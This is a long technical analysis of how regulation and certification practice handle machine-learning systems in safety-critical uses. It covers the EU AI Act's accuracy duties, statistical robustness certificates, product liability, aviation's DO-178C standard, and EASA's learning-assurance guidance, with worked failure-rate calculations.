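Safety engineers would object, correctly, that these requirements set no numerical limit on failures. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the maker must declare its accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage, adds that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. No authority has to set a minimum. The supplier of the switching adviser could declare that 99.9% of its recommendations are safe, which is far below the grid company's target.

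Article 9 does not set a limit on acceptable risk either. It requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable, and the maker of a self-assessed system makes that judgment. An earlier version of the Act would have required makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final version requires this only as far as is technically feasible through design and development.

The Act's defenders can reply, as supporters of the general frameworks do, that no single number would suit every use. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* instead offers tests for whether a maker's precautions were appropriate, given the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Article 15 also commits the European Commission to encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares that article with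 machine-learning research to help those who will write the standards and benchmarks.

Standards or sector rules could still set a limit for each critical use, as the EU's rail rules do with their figure of one failure in a billion operating hours. The criticism is therefore right about the Act as it stands, but weaker as a prediction. In the meantime, the duty to declare accuracy is of some use, because a buyer can compare the declared figure with its own limit and hold the maker to it.

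### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to supply both a limit and a test. They assign a decision about values to a public authority and a measurement to engineers.

The authority first publicly sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. For a car's camera, these disturbances include glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which also implies that society tolerates a certain number of accidents. They insist that the developer must not make this choice.

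The developer then tests the system with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For a network that detects pedestrians, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random set of pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of each image, all within ε.
3. Run the copies through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
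4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
5. Use the fitted curve to calculate, for each image, the probability that a disturbance makes the network answer wrongly.
6. Average these probabilities over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. If the total is no higher than δ, the network gets its certificate.

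The margin comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall below the true average. For *n* independent images and a chance α of being wrong, the margin is

√(ln(1/α) / 2*n*).

In their braking example, Levy and Perl set δ at one in a billion per operating hour and compare the network's failure rate directly with it. They also suggest a confidence level of 99% for a limit of this size, but don't work out the number of images. Even if every calculated probability were zero, the margin alone would have to be no more than 10⁻⁹, so

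*n* = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

A million computers, each checking a thousand images a second, would need about 73 years to check the images, not counting the disturbed copies. A limit of one in a thousand would take 2.3 million images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious. A simple test would support the same limit after about 4,600 independent trials with no failures.

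The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and the measured rate is per disturbed image. At SMIRK's ten images a second, an error rate of one in a billion images could still mean a wrong answer every 28,000 hours or so. The paper contains part of a remedy, since it divides δ into a budget for each kind of disturbance, weighted by how often the car encounters it. If the weights counted encounters per hour, the sum would be a rate per hour, although correlated errors would remain a problem, as they were for SMIRK.

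The procedure also samples only images that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures how often a disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one. For SMIRK, this test would have discarded every image in which the detector missed the distant child. A developer would have to measure ordinary errors separately and add them.

The certificate also assumes that inputs in use resemble the sampled images, apart from the agreed disturbances. Levy and Perl state that it does not cover unfamiliar inputs, gradual change in the surroundings, or deliberate attacks, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They want a separate runtime monitor to detect when conditions leave the certified range and trigger a safe response.

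RoMA's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. To calculate a probability of one in a billion, the tool has to extend the curve about six standard deviations from the average, where a few thousand copies provide no data. A statistical check can confirm that the curve fits the middle of the scores, but it provides little evidence about the extremes. In tests on small networks where an exact answer was available, RoMA's estimate was within 1% of that answer. If that means one percentage point, which is how Levy and Perl report a similar comparison for language models, the possible error is ten million times the limit in the braking example.

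The braking example describes the procedure but reports no measured results. Levy and Perl present the certificate as evidence of compliance with Articles 9 and 15, but those articles don't apply directly to cars, so vehicle regulators would have to ask for it themselves.

The proposal's division of labour is still its most valuable part. It provides a public limit that the maker cannot choose, which the Act lacks. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing the network's weights, and the developer could rerun it after every retraining. The test could be quite useful to an assessor for limits around one in a thousand, alongside a separate count of ordinary errors, but it can't show that a system meets a limit of one in a billion.

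### Operational design domains and risk metrics

Stettinger and colleagues instead propose assessing high-risk systems through operational design domains, while De Santis and Esposito propose metric-based risk assessment.

For the factory robot, an assessor who starts from the domain would list the lighting, the speed of the arm, the clothes people wear and the directions they approach from. They would then look for evidence on each condition and restrict the robot's use where there is little of it. An assessor who starts from metrics would choose quantities to measure, such as the share of people the network fails to detect, and derive a risk level from them.

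Metrics are easier to compare between products and to recalculate after retraining, but an average can hide a bad result for one group, as it did for SMIRK's road worker. A domain description that listed work clothes would have led to a separate test. For a machine that can injure people, it therefore makes sense to define the domain first and measure within each part of it. Somebody must still decide how many misses are too many, because neither the domain description nor the metrics include that limit.

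### Who pays when an approved product harms someone

Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE mark, which shows that a product may be sold in the EU, does not protect the manufacturer from claims for compensation under product liability law. In many cases, a completed conformity assessment doesn't even establish that the product meets every mandatory safety requirement.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The product's manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of any defective component that the manufacturer built in. If the manufacturer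 is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as its manufacturer.

This weakens Borg and colleagues' reason for setting aside ALTAI's question on redress, which was that the driver remains responsible. Someone hurt by ghost braking could claim against both the carmaker and Company X.

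The directive also makes proof somewhat easier for accident victims, as Fernández Llorca and Gómez wanted. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect was likely. The logs and documentation required by the AI Act could be valuable evidence. For cars and machines, however, there are not yet any AI-specific requirements that a victim could accuse the maker of breaking.

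In most countries, a maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is narrower for software, because a maker who controls a product through updates is generally liable for defects that an update introduces or that a missing safety update leaves in place. The carelessness of a driver or a factory owner, and any claim against the body that approved the product, are mainly matters for national law.

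## Aircraft software certification and neural networks

Aircraft, like cars, fall under their own sector's rules instead of the EU AI Act's direct duties. The main document for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It is probably the most demanding software standard in wide use, and aviation regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit for approval.

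DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, such as ensuring that test procedures are correct, and developers choose how to meet them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) combines the standard with Scrum, a method of working in short cycles, but developers still need evidence for every objective they claim to meet.

### How the worst failure sets the level

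Before anyone writes code, safety engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or malfunctioned. The worst credible effect determines both how often that function may fail and the assurance level of its software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the aircraft function, per flight hour | Objectives for the software | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
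| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No requirement |
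| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | No requirement |

The failure limits are those for large airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to show that equipment meets them. Each limit applies to a function of the aircraft, such as controlling its pitch, and engineers divide it among the hardware parts that perform the function, with no share for software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and grade the rigour of its development instead. Engineers leave out errors in conventional software when they add up the ways a function can fail.

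Approval at level A therefore means that the developers followed the strictest process, which regulators accept for functions whose failure rate must be below one in a billion hours. It doesn't mean that anybody has measured the software's failure rate. Levy and Perl hold a car's neural network directly to one failure in a billion hours, a test that aviation does not apply to conventional software at any level.

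### Requirements, code and tests

A conventional program could warn pilots on the ground when they are about to pass a No Entry sign by comparing the aircraft's position with a map of the airport. The system requirement might be to warn them at least 70 metres before the sign. The developers turn this into a high-level software requirement (calculate the distance to the nearest sign ten times a second), then into low-level requirements that give the formula and the units, and finally into code. At level A, they must document the links between all four stages in both directions, and the links to the tests.

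Showing compliance with DO-178C takes a lot of record-keeping. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), the project's tracking tool lists 16 items of evidence for the single objective of showing that high-level requirements can be traced to system requirements.

Following the links forward shows whether the developers have forgotten a requirement, and following them backward reveals code that no requirement explains. Suppose a programmer has added a few lines that mute the warning while the pilot is using the radio. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), an assessor will object to such code even if it works correctly. The developers must delete it or write a requirement for it. Safety engineers must then assess the new requirement, because it doesn't come from the system's own requirements. They might well ask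 what happens if air traffic control is talking as the aircraft approaches the sign.

The tests come from the requirements, and *structural coverage* measures how much of the code they exercise. Suppose the warning sounds if the sign is close, the aircraft is moving and the system is switched on. Statement coverage, which level C requires, means the tests run every line at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, so the tests must include a case where the warning sounds and one where it doesn't. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four of the eight possible combinations. If the tests never reach some of the code, that code may be unnecessary, or the tests or requirements may be incomplete.

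The level also determines who may check the work. At levels A and B, someone other than the author must confirm that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones and that the tests have run every statement. At level C, the author may do both checks.

None of this shows that the requirements themselves are right. A program can meet all its requirements and still crash an aircraft, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

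### Three billion hours of testing

It might seem simpler to fly the software for long enough to see how often it fails. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

*T* = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours through testing would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 340 years, and testers would have to start over after a single failure or a change to the software.

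Butler and Finelli at NASA made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure of a system that just met the target, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

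Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as the testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting. This multiplies the reliability only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, and that experiments with multiple versions gave reason to doubt it.

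The one exception they found is a system that receives only one input a month. If testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that, for software people really depend on, the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

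The industry therefore relies on evidence about process and design. Developers still test a great deal, but mainly to find mistakes. However, nobody can convert a well-kept set of trace links into a failure rate. Regulators rely on engineering judgement and long experience to link rigour to reliability, and that experience comes from software that people wrote line by line.

### Where a trained network breaks the scheme

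Suppose the developers replace the airport map with a camera and a neural network that recognises No Entry signs. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares such networks with each DO-178C objective and finds that traceability and coverage cause the most difficulty.

Traceability fails for neural networks because, as Terrier observed, no requirement explains an individual weight. A detector for high-resolution camera images can have about 100 million weights, and each contributes slightly to many decisions but determines none of them alone. Nobody can identify the equivalent of the muted warning either, because if the network has learned to ignore signs next to a parked lorry, that behaviour is spread over millions of weights that look alike.

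DO-178C has a provision for data files that change how a program behaves. Developers might try to classify a neural network's weights as such a file, but they would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from it. This is feasible for a list of sign positions, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

Coverage, by contrast, fails because tests can easily reach 100%. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it performs the same operations whatever image it receives. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all the code. The developers could therefore meet the objective by running one photograph of an empty taxiway through the network, without ever testing it on an image that contains a sign.

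The remaining link between requirement and behaviour is statistical. The requirement might be that the network finds the sign in 90% of images, and the evidence is how it did on a sample. That evidence is useful only if the images in service resemble the sample. Pai points out that once training has stopped, the network always gives the same answer for the same image, so the uncertainty is about which images the aircraft will encounter and which of them the network gets wrong.

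### The EASA and Daedalean studies

EASA investigated these problems in two joint studies with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops neural networks for aircraft. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a landing guidance system as its example. The second ended in May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents the second study and summarises the first.

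The studies' main result was a new development process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The studies added a second V in the middle, making a W. Developers derive data requirements from the system requirements, collect the data, train the network and test it on images not used in training. They then install the network on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Before the final check against the system requirements, they also verify independently that the data was suitable and that they used it correctly. This gives an assessor documented data and a controlled training process to examine, although it doesn't explain any of the network's individual weights.

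The second study examined the computers used to train and run the network. Training normally takes place on graphics processors (GPUs), perhaps rented from a cloud company, and the finished network runs on a different machine in the aircraft. Errors in the training software can therefore affect the network even though that software never runs on the aircraft. In April 2021, TensorFlow, a popular training program, had more than 12,000 source files. GPU makers also keep much of their hardware and driver software secret, so an aircraft company can hardly produce certification evidence for either. Cima and colleagues consider custom chips easier to inspect, but the developer has to design and verify them.

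Engineers can at least show that the network in the aircraft is the one they trained. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a study from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. Two computers can give slightly different results for the same network because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Suppose a network that estimates distance is allowed an error of at most four metres, and its largest error in testing was three. The aircraft's version then meets the limit on the same test images if its answers never differ from the original's by more than one metre. The strictest option is to make both versions agree to the last bit.

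The two studies were exploratory. Daedalean wanted to sell such systems, and the second report includes a disclaimer that it should not create any expectation of certification. EASA has since used the findings in its guidance on machine learning.

### A runway-sign reader at level C

Dmitriev and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper that a neural network can already meet every level D objective in the existing standard. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and level D has no objectives for those, so the missing trace links don't matter. The argument is sound for level D, but it depends on that level having so few objectives. The network must also stop learning before it goes into service.

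Level C does have objectives for low-level requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to reach level C with a system that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. They had placed an earlier version at level D because it only gave pilots extra information. The new version could trigger a cockpit warning or brake automatically, for instance if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission. A version for fully autonomous taxiing would need level B or A.

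Their solution was to use two different networks and compare them:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes likely areas and then classifies them |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developer | One person or group | A different person or group |

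A conventional program passes on the first network's output only if the second network detects the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Aviation practice allows parts that are sufficiently different and check each other to each have a lower level than the whole system. Each network therefore needs only level D, which it can meet.

The team also restored some traceability to the data. Its requirements specified three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and distances of 10 to 16 metres. Software linked each image to the requirements it covered, so an assessor could see at once that one set of 552 images contained 96 with fog and only 48 with snow.

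The team analysed 23 objectives for level C. It counts 14 as met directly and four as met by testing the network itself instead of the final code on the aircraft's computer. It justifies the other five by the use of two networks, but in its detailed analysis it gives that reason for only four, which concern traceability and coverage. The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control. The team expects ordinary methods to work for this objective but did not apply them.

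Using two networks compensates for the missing evidence but doesn't supply it, so the case for level C depends on the networks making different errors. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here. Different developers, training images and designs make shared errors less likely, but both networks learned from simulated scenes and both may fail on the same sign in fog. Comparing their answers can't reveal an error that both make. The team reports how closely the answers agree, but not how often both networks were wrong about the same image, which would have been the most useful figure for an assessor.

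The comparison is also fairly lenient. The two boxes' overlap must be at least 32% of the total area they cover, so boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half their area. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to meet a safety target. The amount of data is also modest. Even a perfect result on 552 independent images would only show that a network's error rate was probably below one in 180.

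"Certifiable" in the paper's title is the developers' own assessment of the system, and they report no approval by an authority. The paper is useful because it shows exactly which objectives a network can't meet by itself.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a network's required accuracy from a tolerable failure rate, a step that SMIRK's developers left out. His example is an aircraft system that warns pilots about No Entry signs. Because pilots also watch for the signs, he treats a failure of the warning as minor and limits it to one in 1,000 flight hours.

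An earlier safety analysis had allocated part of this limit to missed signs. Assuming two signs per flight, Pai derives a target of no more than one missed sign in 5,000. He then works out how many images of a sign the system can examine before the pilot must react. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the network must recognise the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The system examines 12 images in that time and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

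The system therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more of the 12 images. If it misses one image in ten and the errors are independent, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005,

or one sign in 20,000. This is four times better than the target, which the system would still just meet if the network missed 12.4% of images. A network that is wrong surprisingly often can thus be good enough, provided that it gets several independent chances. An earlier study of the same system had allowed a miss rate of 19% and required only five detections. By Pai's formula, that system would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice as many as the target allows.

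As in the SMIRK calculation, the weak point is the assumption of independence. If the network always failed on either all 12 images of a sign or none, it would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says he uses the assumption only to write the requirements and that developers must test the finished system on realistic image sequences. This is reasonable, but it makes the target for whole signs the decisive test. The rate per image is useful mainly as a guide for the people who train the network.

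Targets of this size make testing feasible again. By the 3/λ rule, 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign would support a miss rate of at most one in 5,000. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches for a level C network that finds runways. Supporting that limit would take 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. That project also trains its network on every runway it will encounter in service. Memorisation, normally a fault in machine learning, helps here because the number of runways is finite, although the weather and light still vary.

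Pai has so far analyzed only missed signs. He assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, and he admits that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic. A false warning might make a pilot brake suddenly on a busy taxiway.

### Proving what a small network will do

*Formal verification* checks a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. An engineer states a property, for example that a collision-avoidance network never advises a sharp turn if the other aircraft is far away and moving slowly. A program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample.

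In the best-known early success, researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each unit in these networks is either off or passes on a weighted sum, so a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex rules out most of them without checking each one, but its running time can still grow exponentially with network size. Levy and Perl put the practical limit for exact proofs at a few thousand units. They also note that the verifier needs access to the network's internals, which a supplier may refuse.

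Faster verification methods exist, but they may not determine whether a property holds. In a review of the field, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which none was both complete and able to handle large networks. A neural network that processes camera images also lacks a precise specification to verify it against.

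ACAS Xu doesn't have that problem, since its designers had already calculated the right advice for each situation and stored it in a huge table. Even a heavily reduced version takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can replace most of the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center combine the network and the table in what they call a *Safety Net*. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer for each entry the network gets wrong. In flight, the system checks this short list first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times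 smaller for vertical ones.

This comes closest to the intent of DO-178C. The table is a complete specification, and the developers check the network against all of it, so it doesn't matter that nobody can explain the weights. But the check covers only the exact values in the table, not the situations between them. The tables for the real systems are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones in the study. Zietsman points out that the guarantee also depends on the table's assumptions, such as perfect sensors.

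According to Christensen and colleagues, engineers have shown that learned components can fit the existing certification process up to level C in selected cases, but standard verification methods are not yet sufficient for higher levels. EASA is trying to fill part of this gap with its new rules for machine learning.

### Traceability for AI governance documents

Zietsman accepts that nobody can trace a network's behaviour to requirements, but argues that the documents that govern an AI system, such as company policies and the standing instructions developers give a chatbot or an AI agent, could still meet aviation's standards. Such a document should link each rule to a way of checking it, state what counts as sufficient evidence, and say when it expires. The idea of expiry comes from DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools, which requires developers to show that a tool's approval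 still holds if the environment in which they use it changes.

Zietsman scored 34 such documents using PromptQ, a framework that he designed and promotes, and 32 fell below his threshold. He acknowledges that using his own framework makes the result partly circular. None of the documents contained an expiry condition, and this finding is more convincing than the overall scores because anyone can check it.

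The analogy with aviation is also limited, because an AI model may not follow even a perfectly written instruction, whereas a compiler turns code into predictable behaviour. Zietsman concedes this and claims only that people can tell from a document's expiry conditions when to review it. For example, a grid company's policy on its switching adviser could lapse whenever the supplier retrains the model.

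## The European aviation regulator's rules for machine learning

EASA, which approves aircraft in Europe, has made the most detailed attempt so far to turn the principles of trustworthy AI into certification requirements. Its main text is a 283-page concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA already uses it in certification projects, where the agency writes special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover.

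EASA started from the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements. An annex to the concept paper contains the ALTAI questions, adapted to aviation. The questions on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness fill eight pages, and those on robustness and safety fill five. But in the main text, the ethics assessment takes up about seven pages, and the checks on data and training take up nearly 40.

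The main text has four blocks. One of EASA's worked examples, the camera-based landing guidance system from its first study with Daedalean, helps to show what each block covers. Suppose that a neural network finds the runway in the camera image and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct path. (The details and figures for this system, here and below, are invented.)

| Block | What the applicant does | A question about the landing system |
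|---|---|---|
| AI trustworthiness analysis | Describes the users, tasks and operating conditions, then assesses safety, information security and ethics | What could happen if the display guided the pilot towards a taxiway? |
| AI assurance | Shows that the data and training produced a model that meets its requirements, and that engineers can investigate its behaviour | How often does the network mistake a taxiway for a runway? |
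| Human factors for AI | Designs the explanations, alerts and division of work, and plans for errors and failures | Will the pilot notice that the network is unsure? |
| AI safety risk mitigation | Adds protection where nobody can fully explain the model | Does the system compare the runway's position with a map? |

Unlike a company that fills in ALTAI, the applicant has to submit its evidence to EASA, which can refuse approval.

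### AI levels and criticality

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, from background data processing to advanced automation. Levels 1 to 3 each have two sublevels.

| Level | Role of the AI | What a landing system might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without user interaction or a link to decisions | Sort stored runway images |
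| 1A | Assists a person | Highlight the runway on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Recommend abandoning the approach |
| 2A | Cooperates, acting automatically under human oversight | Steer along a path the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates on a shared task | Work out a new approach with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Land the aircraft while somebody supervises remotely |
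| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Land the aircraft alone |

The applicant has more duties at higher AI levels, especially duties that concern people. A level 1 system needs explanations its user can understand, while a level 2 system also needs a workable way for the person and the machine to share authority. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

An applicant's duties also increase with the harm a failure could do, which the AI level doesn't measure. A level 1A display that guides a pilot to the wrong runway or taxiway in poor visibility could kill everyone on board, whereas a level 2 system that automatically adjusts cabin lighting could not. EASA therefore sets the applicant's objectives according to both the AI level and the assurance level.

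Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on EASA's proposed rules, reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers. The association warns against rules that could appear to grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such settings and wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as everything else on an aircraft.

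Pilots have jobs to protect, but they also know how hard it is to take over from a machine at short notice. Their objection applies mainly to levels 2 and 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA doesn't expect to approve any level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects level 3B approvals in 2050. The demand for equal standards is harder to meet, even at level 1. EASA agrees with it if it means equal safety, but no large neural network could pass if it means tracing every part of the software to a requirement, as DO-178C specifies at its higher levels.

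### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces that kind of tracing with *learning assurance*, which is planned, documented work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished component must perform as required, cope with disturbances (*robustness*), and do about as well on new inputs as on those the developers used (*generalisation*). The steps follow the W-shaped process from the Daedalean studies.

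The applicant begins with the system as a whole. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) list the objectives for this stage in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The applicant identifies the users and their goals, divides the tasks between them and the system, and breaks the system down into functions. The applicant also states the conditions in which the system will operate, such as daylight, clear weather and paved runways. This stage produces a description of the intended operation and a breakdown that shows exactly which function the network performs.

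The applicant then writes requirements for the learned component. For the landing system, one requirement might be that the network places the runway's edges within two metres of their true position in 99% of images. The applicant also defines the component's operational design domain, a term EASA uses more narrowly than the car industry does. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and reserves "operational design domain" for the learned component, which needs a more detailed description. For the landing system, this description would include the angle of the sun to the lens, raindrops on the glass and the number of pixels the runway fills. The applicant must give the range and distribution of each parameter and, where possible, link the parameter to the system's operating conditions.

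This description determines what data to collect. The developers write requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, check the images against them, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets. If images from one approach are in both the training and test sets, the network may score well because it was trained on images of the same airport. The developers could prevent this by reserving whole airports for the test. The evidence from this step includes the data requirements, the results of the checks and a record of each image's origin.

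For training, the developers describe the network's design, choose performance measures, and record the software, settings and data used for each version. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains how EASA treats the training software. An applicant that wants to rely on this software as evidence must have it qualified. EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model, which is much easier to examine than a rented cloud computer.

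Next, the developers test the trained model on the reserved data. They must report its performance, calculate a numerical bound on generalisation (how much worse it could do on new images), and analyse its robustness to noise, unusual conditions and inputs from outside its domain. For the landing system, they might add glare to the test images, or show the network a straight road that looks like a runway.

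Engineers then move the model from the training computer to the aircraft, often compressing it first, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. EASA requires them to document every such change and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. Their evidence includes a comparison of the original and changed models, alongside the usual records for airborne software and hardware.

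Finally, the engineers verify the model again on the aircraft's computer. A network that found the runway in every test image might still run too slowly there, making the display lag behind the aircraft's movement. The engineers also have to confirm independently that the data was suitable, and test the complete landing system against its original requirements. An applicant that later changes the hardware must determine which of these steps to repeat.

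In service, the system records data for monitoring and accident investigation. EASA doesn't allow it to keep learning in flight. Developers can retrain it on the ground, but must introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

With these records, an auditor can trace a condition such as low sun to the images that contain it, then to the training run and the version on the aircraft. If a pilot reports that the display failed at sunset, investigators can check whether the training data contained enough sunset images.

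EASA leaves the choice of methods largely to the applicant. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, found no regulatory guidance on how to define the domains, so they developed a five-step process with standard tables. When they tried it on a collision-avoidance system with neural networks like those in the Safety Net, it produced a more detailed operational design domain than earlier work on the same problem. They acknowledge that the process meets only some of EASA's objectives and can't support a complete assurance case alone.

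### MLEAP and the measurement problems

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They studied how to show that data is complete and representative, that a model generalises, and that both the model and the training algorithm are robust. According to EASA (2024), the consortium assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples and proposed a general development pipeline for the W-shaped process. EASA used the early findings in its 2024 guidance. Applicants therefore have candidate methods, but Werner and colleagues found in 2026 that EASA still prescribed none.

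Simple arithmetic shows why the problems are difficult. If the landing system's domain has ten parameters and the developers divide each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. A dataset with one image of each would be huge and still reveal little about how reliable the network is in any of them. Covering every pair of ranges from different parameters is far easier, since there are only 1,125 pairs and a few dozen well-chosen images can include them all. But those images might miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens are all present.

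For generalisation, EASA asks for a numerical bound. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theory, such as measures of a model's complexity. A classical result in learning theory states that, with probability 1 − δ, a classifier's true error rate exceeds its error rate on *n* independent training examples by no more than

√( (*d* (ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / *n* ),

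where *d* measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. For *d* = 10,000, a million images and 95% confidence, the bound is about 25 percentage points. A network with an error rate of 1% in training could thus be wrong about a quarter of the time in service, as far as this result can show. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take some 1.35 billion images. Modern vision networks are usually far more complex than this example, which makes the bound even less useful.

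Fresh test data gives a much better estimate. With 100,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points at the same confidence, whatever the size of the network. This holds only if the test images are independent and resemble what the aircraft will encounter, so the applicant still has to obtain representative data.

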